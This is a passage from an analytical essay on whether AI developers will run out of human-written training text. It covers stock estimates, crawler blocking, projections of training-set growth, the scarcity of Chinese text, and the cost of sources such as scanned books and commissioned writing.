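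Economists would call new writing a *renewable resource*, like the fish in a fishery. Unlike catching a fish, training on a post doesn't remove it from the stock. But the trained model then answers questions that people would have posted, so using the resource slows its regrowth, and meanwhile the old posts go out of date. Suppose writers add 10 units of useful text a year and the stock loses 10% of its usefulness a year. The stock then settles at 100 units, where additions equal losses. If posting drops to one unit a year, the stock will eventually settle at 10, but after five years it will still have nearly two-thirds of its original usefulness, so a developer could easily overlook the loss for that long.

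The loss is tiny in volume. Stack Overflow's archive has about 60 million questions and answers. Even at 500 tokens each, that makes 30 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set. The harm is in subjects where old answers become wrong, such as new software.

Some of the missing writing may only have moved out of public view. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and companies' internal wikis. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that chats with a model belong to the company that runs it, which favours whichever company attracted users first. A forecaster would then need to model a separate inflow of data for each developer, and outsiders can't see most of these inflows.

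### Pages that crawlers may not collect

Developers gather web text with *crawlers*, programs that visit pages and copy them. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 analysis by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, was the first to draw wide attention to how quickly owners were adding these requests. According to 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, the analysis sampled 14,000 sites and found about 5% newly restricted overall, but 28% of the most actively maintained and critical sources.

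Later surveys show the same unevenness. In August and September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data. Among the top thousand it was 25.2%, and among news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting it was 55.4%. The 2026 figures vary with the sample:

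- Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, a survey of 11,100 sites by a company that sells scraping tools, puts explicit blocks on GPTBot at 8.4%. A further 27.2% of sites block all crawlers without naming any.
- Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) breaks the survey down by sector. 64% of newspaper sites block at least one AI crawler by name.
- IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by a news-industry standards body, finds that 41.3% of the sites in its sample block the crawler of Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers train on.
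- *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) looked at start-up companies' sites in November 2026, and 82.1% of 569 named no AI crawler at all.

These samples are too different from each other to give a trend. But they do show that counting sites understates the loss, because the owners who have the text that developers want most are also the most likely to block.

Web data fits the economic model of a *common pool*. In early American oil fields, several landowners often sat above one reservoir, and the oil belonged to whoever pumped it up, so each of them drilled as fast as possible. Copying a web page doesn't use it up, but permission to copy can disappear, so developers have the same reason to hurry. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web text, came from domains that by August 2025 blocked Common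 Crawl from those same pages. Anyone who copied the pages in time still has them. Latecomers can still get the copies in FineWeb-Edu because it is public, but they can't get a company's private crawl that way. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, measured a 65% rise in crawling for AI training over six months in 2025. That rise is consistent with a race to collect data, but also with ordinary growth in the number of developers.

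So far the blocks have done limited damage. FineWeb-Edu is drawn from a larger set, FineWeb, and the share of FineWeb that passes FineWeb-Edu's test of educational quality has grown slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% of tokens in the 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025.

Some paywalled text may also have been used for training already. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, asked OpenAI's models to pick out real paragraphs of paywalled programming books from among paraphrases. If a model does this better for books published before its training ended than for later books, it was probably trained on the earlier ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups of books, GPT-4o scored 0.82 and an older model 0.54. The test used only 24 books, and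 the plausible range for GPT-4o is 0.60 to 0.96, so the result is suggestive at best.

A block can also start a negotiation. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawler under licensing agreements but block other AI crawlers. Their text has moved to a more expensive part of the cost curve, and a forecaster should treat it differently from text that is gone.

### Human text mixed with machine text

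Text written before ChatGPT's release is a fixed stock, because nobody can add to it, and almost all of it is known to be human. The later web is a common pool that people pollute with chatbot text. Someone who posts a chatbot's answer saves time, but everyone who later trains on the page has to separate that answer from human writing.

Few studies have measured the mixture of human and machine text. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 Reddit posts through a detector of machine text and estimated that the share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. They found no such difference in comments. This comparison doesn't give the overall share of machine text, because any rise common to both groups cancels out.

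Human writing can become less useful as training data even when people write every word of it. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) call their version of this problem the "curse of precision" in *Market Design for AI*. If a thousand writers make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out in training. If they all consulted the same chatbot, they share its mistakes, and adding more of their text doesn't help. People rely more on a better model, which makes their writing more uniform and less useful for training the next one. This differs from model collapse, in which models get worse from training on their own output, because here people keep producing new text.

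In the theory, original writers make independent errors and imitators share a common one. The model's precision K, which is higher when its answers are closer to the truth, is

K = S_O + S_C / (1 + (σ² + λK)β²S_C)

S_O and S_C are the stocks of original and imitative text. β is how strongly imitators share the common error, σ² is how large that error would be without AI, and λ is how much a better model enlarges it. If β = 1 and σ² = 0.01, then with no original text and no feedback (λ = 0), even an infinite amount of imitative text can't raise precision K above 100. A feedback of λ = 0.0002 halves that ceiling to 50. With that feedback, adding 50 units of original text raises precision from 50 to about 87 rather than 100, because the better model makes the imitators more alike and cuts their contribution from 50 to 37.

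Scarcity doesn't raise the price enough to keep original writers with better options in this market. The buyer can't tell original text from the rest, so it pays one price for all of it. If only one unit in ten is original and the rest has become nearly worthless, the buyer won't pay more than about a tenth of what original text is worth, however rare it gets. Those writers leave, and the model can't get past its ceiling.

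This result is theoretical, with no data behind it, and depends heavily on that single price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that if the buyer could pay by type, it would keep paying original writers well and they wouldn't leave. Developers already filter text for quality and commission work from named experts, so they can tell the types apart at least some of the time. The model also assumes a buyer who considers only immediate profit. Still, the result gives forecasters a reason not to take a low price for text as proof that good text is plentiful.

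### What each kind of data allows a forecaster to say

| Kind of data | What can run out | Economic model | Forecast it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text that developers can copy | Text new to a model | Fixed stock, with no scarcity rent | A range of dates for full use, from the stock and the largest training set |
| Archives under licence | The premium for exclusive access | Durable good | Fees that fall as more developers buy, unless each new model needs a new licence; no exhaustion date |
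| New posts and articles | The inflow of fresh text | Renewable resource, whose regrowth slows as people turn to chatbots | A slow decline in up-to-date text, separately for each subject |
| Websites that can block crawlers | Permission to collect | Common pool with a race to collect | The share still open in each sector, with sudden changes after lawsuits or deals |
| Text written before ChatGPT | Text known to be human | Fixed stock | A firm upper limit on its size |
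| Text written since | Purity and variety | Common pool that people pollute | Scenarios for the cost of sorting; no date until someone measures the mixture |

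## Estimate the stock and the date when training sets reach it

Forecasters can calculate a date of full use for only one kind of data in the table, existing text that developers can copy. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of this text and the growth of training sets, and people still rely on their figures. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites them for the claim that high-quality public text could run out within six years. Since 2024, developers have released some evidence about whether training sets grew as Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

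### How much text the web holds

There is no complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each appears in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The 100 words gave a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Google's counts are also imprecise. For the same words, its regular search page showed about half as many results as the programming interface used for the estimate.

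The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, not counting code and layout. One byte stores one English letter or space, and a token averages about four bytes. So the raw stock of the indexed web is:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published figure is 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that repeats this multiplication many times with values drawn from each factor's range. The result is probably higher because two of the ranges are lopsided. For example, the number of pages could be almost five times the median but is unlikely to be less than 40% of it. It also causes most of the uncertainty because its range is twelvefold, compared with about 1.3-fold for bytes per page.

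The free archive Common Crawl has 75 billion distinct web addresses. At the same 1,750 tokens per page, that makes 130 trillion tokens, or about a quarter of the indexed web.

For the whole web, including closed platforms and private messages, Villalobos and colleagues took their estimate of the text that people uploaded in 2024, assumed that the average user had always written at that rate, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, with a range of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. As a separate check on the closed platforms, they divided the text on a few large sites by each site's share of web traffic. Using Facebook, with 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, gives about 3,000 trillion tokens on all such platforms together. Using Reddit, an open site included for comparison, gives only 140 trillion. Because these results differ by a factor of about twenty, the 3,100 trillion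 total is reliable only to an order of magnitude, and its stated range looks too narrow.

### From raw stock to effective stock

Most web text is too poor to be worth training on. One experiment filtered Common Crawl down to 20% of its original size with ordinary methods, then ranked the remaining text by quality. The best model was trained on only the better half, or 10% of the original. Other researchers discarded less and still got good results. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable share at 10 to 40%.

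They then allowed for repetition, because a model can gain from reading the same text repeatedly. The study they relied on put the maximum gain at 3 to 15 times the original amount of text. They capped the gain at five times, because higher values would take an impractical number of passes.

With 20% of the text kept and a threefold gain from repetition, the published result is easy to reproduce:

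510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

This is the effective stock, for which Villalobos and colleagues give a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. The chart in the full paper shows it nearer 400 trillion, which would imply a fourfold gain. In this reconstruction, only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct text, and the other 200 trillion represent the value of training on that text again. In mining terms, repetition improves the recovery rate rather than adding ore.

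Sorting the distinct text into reserves and resources gives a rather different picture from the total of 3,100 trillion:

| Category | Text | Tokens | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve, already collected | The usable 10–40% of Common Crawl | 13–52 trillion | Little, since anyone can download it |
| Probable reserve | The usable 10–40% of the rest of the indexed web | 38–152 trillion | Developers have to crawl it themselves, and some owners refuse |
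| Resource, too poor | What the filters discard from the indexed web | 306–459 trillion | Quality, until someone builds a better filter |
| Resource, out of reach | Closed platforms and private messages | About 2,600 trillion | Privacy, law and competing owners |

The reserve, including the probable part, is about 100 trillion tokens, or 3% of the total. If a better filter recovered a tenth of the discarded text, the reserve would grow by 30 to 45 trillion tokens. The closed platforms appear to hold more text than that, but Villalobos and colleagues doubt that any developer could use it all in one training run, because competing companies own the platforms and the users never agreed to it. They estimate that even if a developer could, the extra text would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half.

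### Two ways to project demand

The simpler projection extends the past growth of training sets. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend line to the training sets of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The sets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.0. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, that trend would pass 1,000 trillion before 2030.

The other projection derives the amount of text from the amount of computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a run with N parameters and D tokens needs C = 6ND operations. At the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20. Substituting this gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore:

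D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of the largest in early 2024, would use about 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would raise the demand for text by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year. The two projections therefore agree closely until around 2030. After that, the projection based on computing grows more slowly because it allows for limits on electricity, chip production and money.

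Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. Their median date for when training sets reach the full stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The formula assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but developers overtrain their models by using more. With k tokens per parameter, the formula becomes D = √(kC/6), so a fivefold increase in k multiplies the text needed by √5, or about 2.2, for the same amount of computing. That is about one year's growth, and it brings the date of full use forward to 2027. A hundredfold increase in k requires ten times as much text and brings the date forward to 2025.

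The full paper uses a small economic model to estimate how far developers will overtrain. In it, an AI company chooses the size of its AI model and training set to maximise profit. Customers buy more when the AI model is better or cheaper. The more sensitive they are to price, the more the company gains from a small model that is cheap to run, so the more it overtrains. Depending on how sensitive customers are to quality and price, the most profitable amount of overtraining ranges from almost none to about a hundredfold.

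But this model treats text as free. If text became expensive, a developer could use much less of it by overtraining less. Going from 400 tokens per parameter back to 20 cuts the text needed by 78% for the same training compute, but makes the trained model 4.5 times as large and correspondingly more expensive to run. The 2025 and 2027 dates leave out this response, just as a forecast that holds oil demand fixed leaves out drivers who buy smaller cars when oil prices rise. The dates are therefore too early if text becomes expensive before then.

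### Working out the date

If the largest training set now has D₀ tokens and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a stock S after

T = ln(S/D₀) / ln g

years. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, used 15 trillion tokens. A stock of 300 trillion is 20 times that, so at 2.4-fold growth it lasts 3.4 years, until about September 2027. (The published median is later, partly because it starts from 10 trillion tokens.) At 1.5-fold growth the same stock lasts 7.4 years, until late 2031.

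| Effective stock | Growth of 1.5 times a year | 2 times | 2.4 times | 3.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 4.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 300 trillion | 7.4 years | 4.3 years | 3.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 600 trillion | 9.1 years | 5.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 10.4 years | 6.1 years | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |

If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock from 300 to 600 trillion tokens delays full use by only 0.8 years, the time demand takes to double. Using the top of the published range instead of the bottom, a tenfold difference, adds 2.6 years. If new writing enlarged the stock by 5% a year, full use would come only about two months later. If demand grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, full use would come four years later with the same stock.

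So a forecaster should spend less effort counting web pages and more finding out how fast training sets are growing. Even the historical rate is unsettled. The last column uses 3.7 times a year, from Epoch AI's running summary of trends in training data, well above the 2.4 in the 2024 paper. At 3.7 times a year, the largest training set would have reached 300 trillion tokens in the summer of 2026.

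### What developers have done since 2024

The disclosed training sets were on the 2.4-fold trend for the first year. In April 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Meta about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, compared with Llama 3's 15 trillion twelve months earlier. But neither set was purely human text, since Alibaba's included material written by its earlier models and Meta's included images and video. The Chinese company Moonshot also departed from the trend in July 2025 when it released Kimi K2, which is much larger than Scout but was trained on only 15.5 trillion tokens.

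The companies with the most capable models have mostly kept their training sets secret, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. The most useful evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the computing used for Claude and that some models used markedly less than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year trained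 on under 10²⁶ operations").

The formula converts 10²⁶ operations into 18 trillion tokens. On the 2.4-fold trend, the largest training set should have held nearly 70 trillion tokens at the start of 2026 and about 150 trillion by December. Taken at face value, the 18 trillion figure would mean that a typical Claude model used about as much text as Llama 3 did in 2024, and that demand has almost stopped growing.

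That conclusion is too strong, because the figure of 18 trillion is based on 20 tokens per parameter. Many recent models are *sparse*, meaning they use only a few of their many groups of parameters for each token. Training them takes six operations per *active* parameter per token, and the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher than 20. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, guesses 60 to 120 for a model with one in eight parameters active. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov moved from 120 to 60 partly to fit Anthropic's disclosure. Overtraining raises the ratio further. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue to pretrain existing models on more text, which would make the later versions overtrained.

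The table shows the formula's results for 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The larger figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run that it knew of in July 2026.

| Tokens per active parameter | Text for 10²⁶ operations | Text for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the classic rule) | 18 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 60 | 32 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 120 | 45 trillion | 100 trillion |
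| 400 (the recent norm for open-weight models) | 82 trillion | 183 trillion |

The classic rule of 20 tokens per parameter underestimates the size of Llama 4 Scout's training set by about a factor of ten. Scout has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. For that much computing, the rule predicts under 4 trillion tokens. Scout is a small model built to be cheap to run, and developers usually overtrain their largest models less because the extra computing costs so much more. Still, the amount of computing alone is not enough to determine the size of a training set.

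The operations Anthropic disclosed include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN cites. If reinforcement learning took half of the total, every number in the table's middle column would fall by 29%. Anthropic's statement also covers only *most* of its models, while the date of full use depends on the largest training set anywhere. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them. At 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, that would mean 55 to 77 trillion tokens.

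So a training set of 150 trillion tokens is possible but somewhat implausible. An ordinary Claude model would need at least 1,350 tokens per active parameter to use that many, and a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 270. A set of 300 trillion by the end of 2026 is much less plausible, since even a run as large as Grok 4's would need over 1,000 tokens per active parameter. This nearly rules out the earliest part of the 2026–2032 interval, as well as growth of 3.7 times a year, which would have produced a set of about 450 trillion tokens by now.

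A shortage of computing power does not explain why Anthropic kept its training runs small. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their peak speed, or about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

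A shortage of text probably didn't keep the runs small, because a developer with plenty of computing and too little text would do better to train a larger model on the same text, which takes more operations. McCandlish's explanation is that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and not only from more computing. There is some support for this from another company. According to Radar Digital, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. This could reflect more text or better use of it, but it is hard to reconcile with a shortage of text already limiting pretraining.

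The 2024 analysis also considered better algorithms, but they did not affect its projected date. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance falls about 2.5-fold a year (with a wide range of 1.3 to 6.3), partly because models make better use of their data. Demand for text grows more slowly if developers use that gain to reach the same performance with fewer resources, but it could keep growing as before if they use it to build better models.

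The date can now be recalculated for different sizes of the largest training set in December 2026, assuming that growth continues at its average rate since April 2024:

- With 40 trillion tokens, growth has averaged 1.5 times a year and full use comes in early 2032.
- With 80 trillion, growth has averaged 1.9 times and full use comes at the end of 2028.
- With 150 trillion, growth has kept to the old trend and full use comes in autumn 2027.

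The disclosed training sets of 2025 and the computing figures of 2026 fit a training set size of 40 to 80 trillion tokens better than 150 trillion. Starting from that range, training sets would reach a stock of 300 trillion tokens between late 2028 and early 2032. Disclosure of one leading company's training set size could narrow this range of dates more than any new survey of the web.

### A smaller stock in Chinese

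The stock of text varies widely by language. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with about 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to figures from the tracking company W3Techs that Stan cites. If the same shares apply to the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, 6.6 trillion of them are Chinese. After the same adjustments for quality and repetition, the effective stock is about 4 trillion tokens for Chinese and about 150 trillion for English.

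A training set the size of Qwen3's would use all the openly available Chinese text if 11% of the set were Chinese. So Chinese developers may already be using all of it, years before the date estimated for the global stock.

These numbers are rough, partly because W3Techs counts websites, not the text on them. Villalobos and colleagues found estimates of the English share of the web ranging from 20% to almost 59%, depending on the method, and they suspect that both Google and Common Crawl cover the non-Western web poorly. Token counts are also less reliable for Chinese than for English. For a sample of modern Chinese poetry, one common program produces about 50% more tokens than another, while the largest difference for English books is about 13%.

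The shortage has more to do with access than with how much people write. China has roughly a fifth of the world's internet users. If they write as much as everyone else, as the estimate for the whole web assumes, they have produced around 600 trillion of the web's 3,100 trillion tokens. Only about 1% of that is on the open web, compared with about 16% for all languages together. Much of the rest is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to ban AI training on their content.

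In geological terms, China has a large resource but a tiny reserve. To enlarge the reserve, its National Data Administration announced a plan in June 2026 to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. These datasets may help with specialised work but are a poor replacement for ordinary prose. Opening WeChat to other developers would add far more text, but it would raise the same privacy objections as using private messages anywhere else.

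Developers can also make up for some of the shortage with text in other languages. Most of what a model learns about chemistry or programming from English text is useful when it answers in Chinese. English text is a much worse substitute for Chinese text about Chinese law, local news or literature. The date when Chinese text runs short therefore depends on what the text is for, and a forecast with a single global date can't account for that.

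## Work out what each further source of human data costs

The stock estimate counts every page as either usable or not. It leaves out paper books and company files, although a developer willing to pay can train on some of them. An *extraction-cost curve* instead ranks sources of text from cheapest to most expensive. The curve below gives the cost of a million tokens (about 800,000 words) from each source, excluding fees to owners.

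At the last section's rate of $140 million for 10²⁶ operations, training a model with a trillion active parameters on a million tokens costs about $8. Text priced at a few cents per million tokens therefore adds very little to a developer's costs. At $100 per million tokens, the text costs far more than a single pass of training on it.

### Web text and the pages that filters discard

Developers have collected most of their training text from the public internet "for virtually no cost", according to Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. A rough calculation gives a similarly low figure of 1 to 8 cents per million usable tokens, if downloading, storing and processing cost 10 cents a gigabyte (an assumed price). A million tokens is about 4 megabytes of plain text, and Villalobos and colleagues put the full size of a web page, with its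 code and layout, at 10 to 20 times its text. A crawler therefore downloads 40 to 80 megabytes for every million tokens. Since only 10 to 40% of the text is good enough to use, every million usable tokens requires 100 to 800 megabytes of downloads.

Some developers can skip the crawling by using a public dataset such as DCLM-Pool, which has over 240 trillion tokens (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*). That is nearly twice the estimated number of tokens in Common Crawl's distinct pages, presumably because DCLM-Pool includes many pages more than once.

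The next source is the text that ordinary filters discard. A developer can find the good pages by running a model over all of it, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If one discarded token in ten is worth keeping, the model has to process ten million tokens to recover one million, which costs about 3 cents with a 1-billion-parameter model and about $2 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Even at $2 per million tokens recovered, the 30 to 45 trillion tokens that a better filter might find would cost only $60 to $90 million.

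But even inexpensive filtering may recover little useful data. Villalobos and colleagues note that in the experiment that kept the best tenth of Common Crawl, adding the rest appeared no better than repeating that tenth.

### Scanned books

Book scanning is the best-documented step on the curve, because authors sued Anthropic and the court made many of the company's records public. Anthropic first downloaded over seven million pirated books for free. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with less legal trouble. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Turvey's team bought millions of printed books in bulk, many of them used, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

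The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) keeps the exact prices secret. However, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025) reported that Anthropic told the court its scanned-books dataset had cost tens of millions of dollars. The Washington Post, excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions*, found that Anthropic used this money to buy and scan "millions of books" within about a year. If Anthropic spent between $20 million and $80 million on two to seven million books, each book cost between $3 and $40, with $10 as a round figure.

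Kandpal and Raffel give typical lengths of 70,000 words for a novel and 300,000 for a textbook, or 87,500 and 375,000 tokens. At $10 a book, a million tokens cost about $110 from novels and $27 from textbooks. The cost ranges from $8 per million tokens for textbooks at $3 each to about $460 for novels at $40 each. Although Anthropic paid for the books, almost all of this is extraction cost, because the buyer of a used book pays the bookseller, not the author.

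Scanning is also slow. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for a contractor to scan 500,000 to two million books in six months. At the upper rate, scanning 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set, would take 10 years if every book were a textbook and 43 years if every book were a novel. A developer in a hurry would have to pay for more scanning lines. Oil engineers pointed out the same complication to Hotelling.

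The cost per book probably rises as developers use up the cheap second-hand ones. Fortune (2026) reported that de Vries, a Dutch dealer in old and rare books, received an email asking to buy books in bulk, with no explanation of what they were for. De Vries, whose books are "expensive and exclusive", doesn't trade in bulk.

In principle, any number of developers could train on the same scan of a book, but Anthropic described its dataset as "available to no other AI company in the world", so competitors have to scan the same titles again. Amazon has a warehouse for scanning books, according to 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. Each developer therefore has its own cost curve, but it can keep its scans forever. If it trains five successive models on the scanned novels, with four passes each, the $110 comes to $5.50 per pass, which is less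 than the computing costs.

### Speech and private records

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a million tokens take about 89 hours of speech. If automatic transcription costs 10 to 40 cents an hour, transcribing that speech costs $9 to $36, which is less than scanned novels cost. Human transcribers at $1 a minute would charge over $5,000.

The amount of usable speech is less clear. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens, but that figure is a conversion, not a count of spoken words. They conclude that video and images together could not prevent a shortage.

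Private records are the largest source, and their cost is the hardest to estimate. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, leaving more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). OpenMined builds tools for sharing private data, so it has a reason to emphasise how much is left. The bigger problem is that the estimate covers every kind of data, not only text. At four bytes per token, 180 zettabytes of text would be about 15 million times as much as people have ever put on the web. Nearly all of it must be video, sensor readings, computer logs and copies, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how much text is left.

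OpenMined also reports that ChatGPT's users send about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt has 40 tokens, that makes 36 trillion tokens a year, more than twice Llama 3's training set. OpenAI already has the prompts on its servers, so their extraction cost is small. But many are repetitive and others are confidential, and OpenAI needs its users' permission to train on them.

A company's own files need cleaning before anyone else can train on them, because they are full of names, salaries and trade secrets. A million tokens is about 1,600 pages. If a person paid $30 an hour takes five minutes to check a page, checking one page in a hundred costs $40 per million tokens, and checking every page costs $4,000. The cost of private records therefore depends mostly on how far their owners trust software to remove this information.

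### Paying people to write

A developer can also pay people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues considered hiring 10 million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. They would produce:

10 million × 40 × 60 × 8 × 365 ≈ 70 trillion words a year

The typists would produce about 88 trillion tokens if they worked every day. Villalobos and colleagues estimate their wages at hundreds of billions of dollars. If the total were $300 billion, a million tokens would cost about $3,400 and each typist would earn about $10 an hour.

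Kandpal and Raffel did a similar calculation to estimate what developers would owe if they paid people to write their training data from scratch. They deliberately kept the estimate low, assuming that writers type 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which comes to about $1,700 per million tokens. Even at that rate, the writing would have cost more than the training for all 64 models they studied, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. Three of the ten companies they examined would have owed more than their annual revenue.

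Neither calculation allows time for thinking. Kandpal and Raffel note that their own paper would have taken about two hours to write at 30 words a minute, but it took considerably longer. The 15th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million, excluding printing, for 40 million words, or $640,000 per million tokens. A professional who earns $50 an hour and finishes 500 words an hour falls in between, at $80,000 per million tokens.

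For text that already exists, these figures are a poor guide to what a developer has to spend, because somebody has already done the writing. For text that doesn't exist yet, they are the extraction cost. That makes commissioned writing the top of the curve:

| Source | Cost per million tokens | Amount available | Basis of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web text | $0.01–0.08 | About 100 trillion usable tokens | Assumed 10 cents a gigabyte |
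| Text recovered from discarded pages | $0.03–2 | 30–45 trillion, if a tenth is usable | Chip rental and an assumed filter |
| Transcribed speech | $9–36 | Unknown | Assumed 10–40 cents an hour |
| Scanned books | $8–460 | About 0.1 trillion per million novels | Court records and typical book lengths |
| Private company records | $40–4,000 | Unknown | Assumed cost of checking pages |
| New text, typed without much thought | $1,700–3,400 | 88 trillion a year from 10 million people | Wages and typing speeds |
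| New text by professionals and experts | $80,000–640,000 | Depends on how many can write it | An assumed hourly rate, and *Britannica* |

The costs for books and for *Britannica* are based on actual spending. The others are accurate only to within about a factor of ten, and real invoices would give better figures.

### A wall or a growing bill

If the cost curve rises steeply just beyond the text that developers already use, they will stop buying more, and the shortage will cap the amount of human data they have. They will keep buying if the curve rises gently, but will spend more and more on data.

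Suppose a developer needs another 20 trillion tokens. Text recovered from discarded pages would cost at most $40 million. Transcripts at $36 per million tokens would cost $720 million, if there were enough of them. Commissioned typing at $3,400 per million tokens would cost $68 billion, about seven times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The cost per token therefore rises gradually at first, then very steeply between transcripts and commissioned writing. Books can't fill the gap, because 20 trillion tokens would take about 230 million novels. Private records might fill it, but their cost is the most uncertain in the table.

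How far up the curve a developer should go depends on the alternatives. The simplest one is to train a larger model on the same text. In the loss formula, let x be the data's share of the avoidable loss divided by the model's share. With both exponents at one third, 1% more text reduces the loss x times as much as a 1% larger model does, and each adds 1% to the computing bill. The most a developer should pay for a new token is therefore:

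p = (x − 1)k

where k is the cost of the computing to train on one token. In a compute-optimal model x is 1, so extra text is worth nothing beyond the cost of training on it. If the text runs out and the model keeps growing, both x and k rise. The table starts from a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens.

| Model size, compared with the start | x | Computing per million tokens | Most worth paying for a million new tokens |
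|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | $8 | $0 |
| 8 times | 2 | $67 | $67 |
| 64 times | 4 | $540 | $1,600 |
| 216 times | 6 | $1,800 | $9,100 |

Novels at $110 become worth scanning when the model is about 11 times its starting size, and commissioned typing at $3,400 becomes worth buying at about 108 times that size. If computing grows fourfold a year, a developer would start scanning novels about 21 months after running out of text and commissioning typing after almost three and a half years. Cheaper chips would delay both dates. The cost of running such large models would bring both dates forward, since more text lets a developer get the same quality from a smaller model.

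Kandpal and Raffel call for research on "price-optimal" models, whose developers would divide a budget between computing and text. For now, developers can treat ordinary text as free and ignore this tradeoff.

### When later sources are worth more

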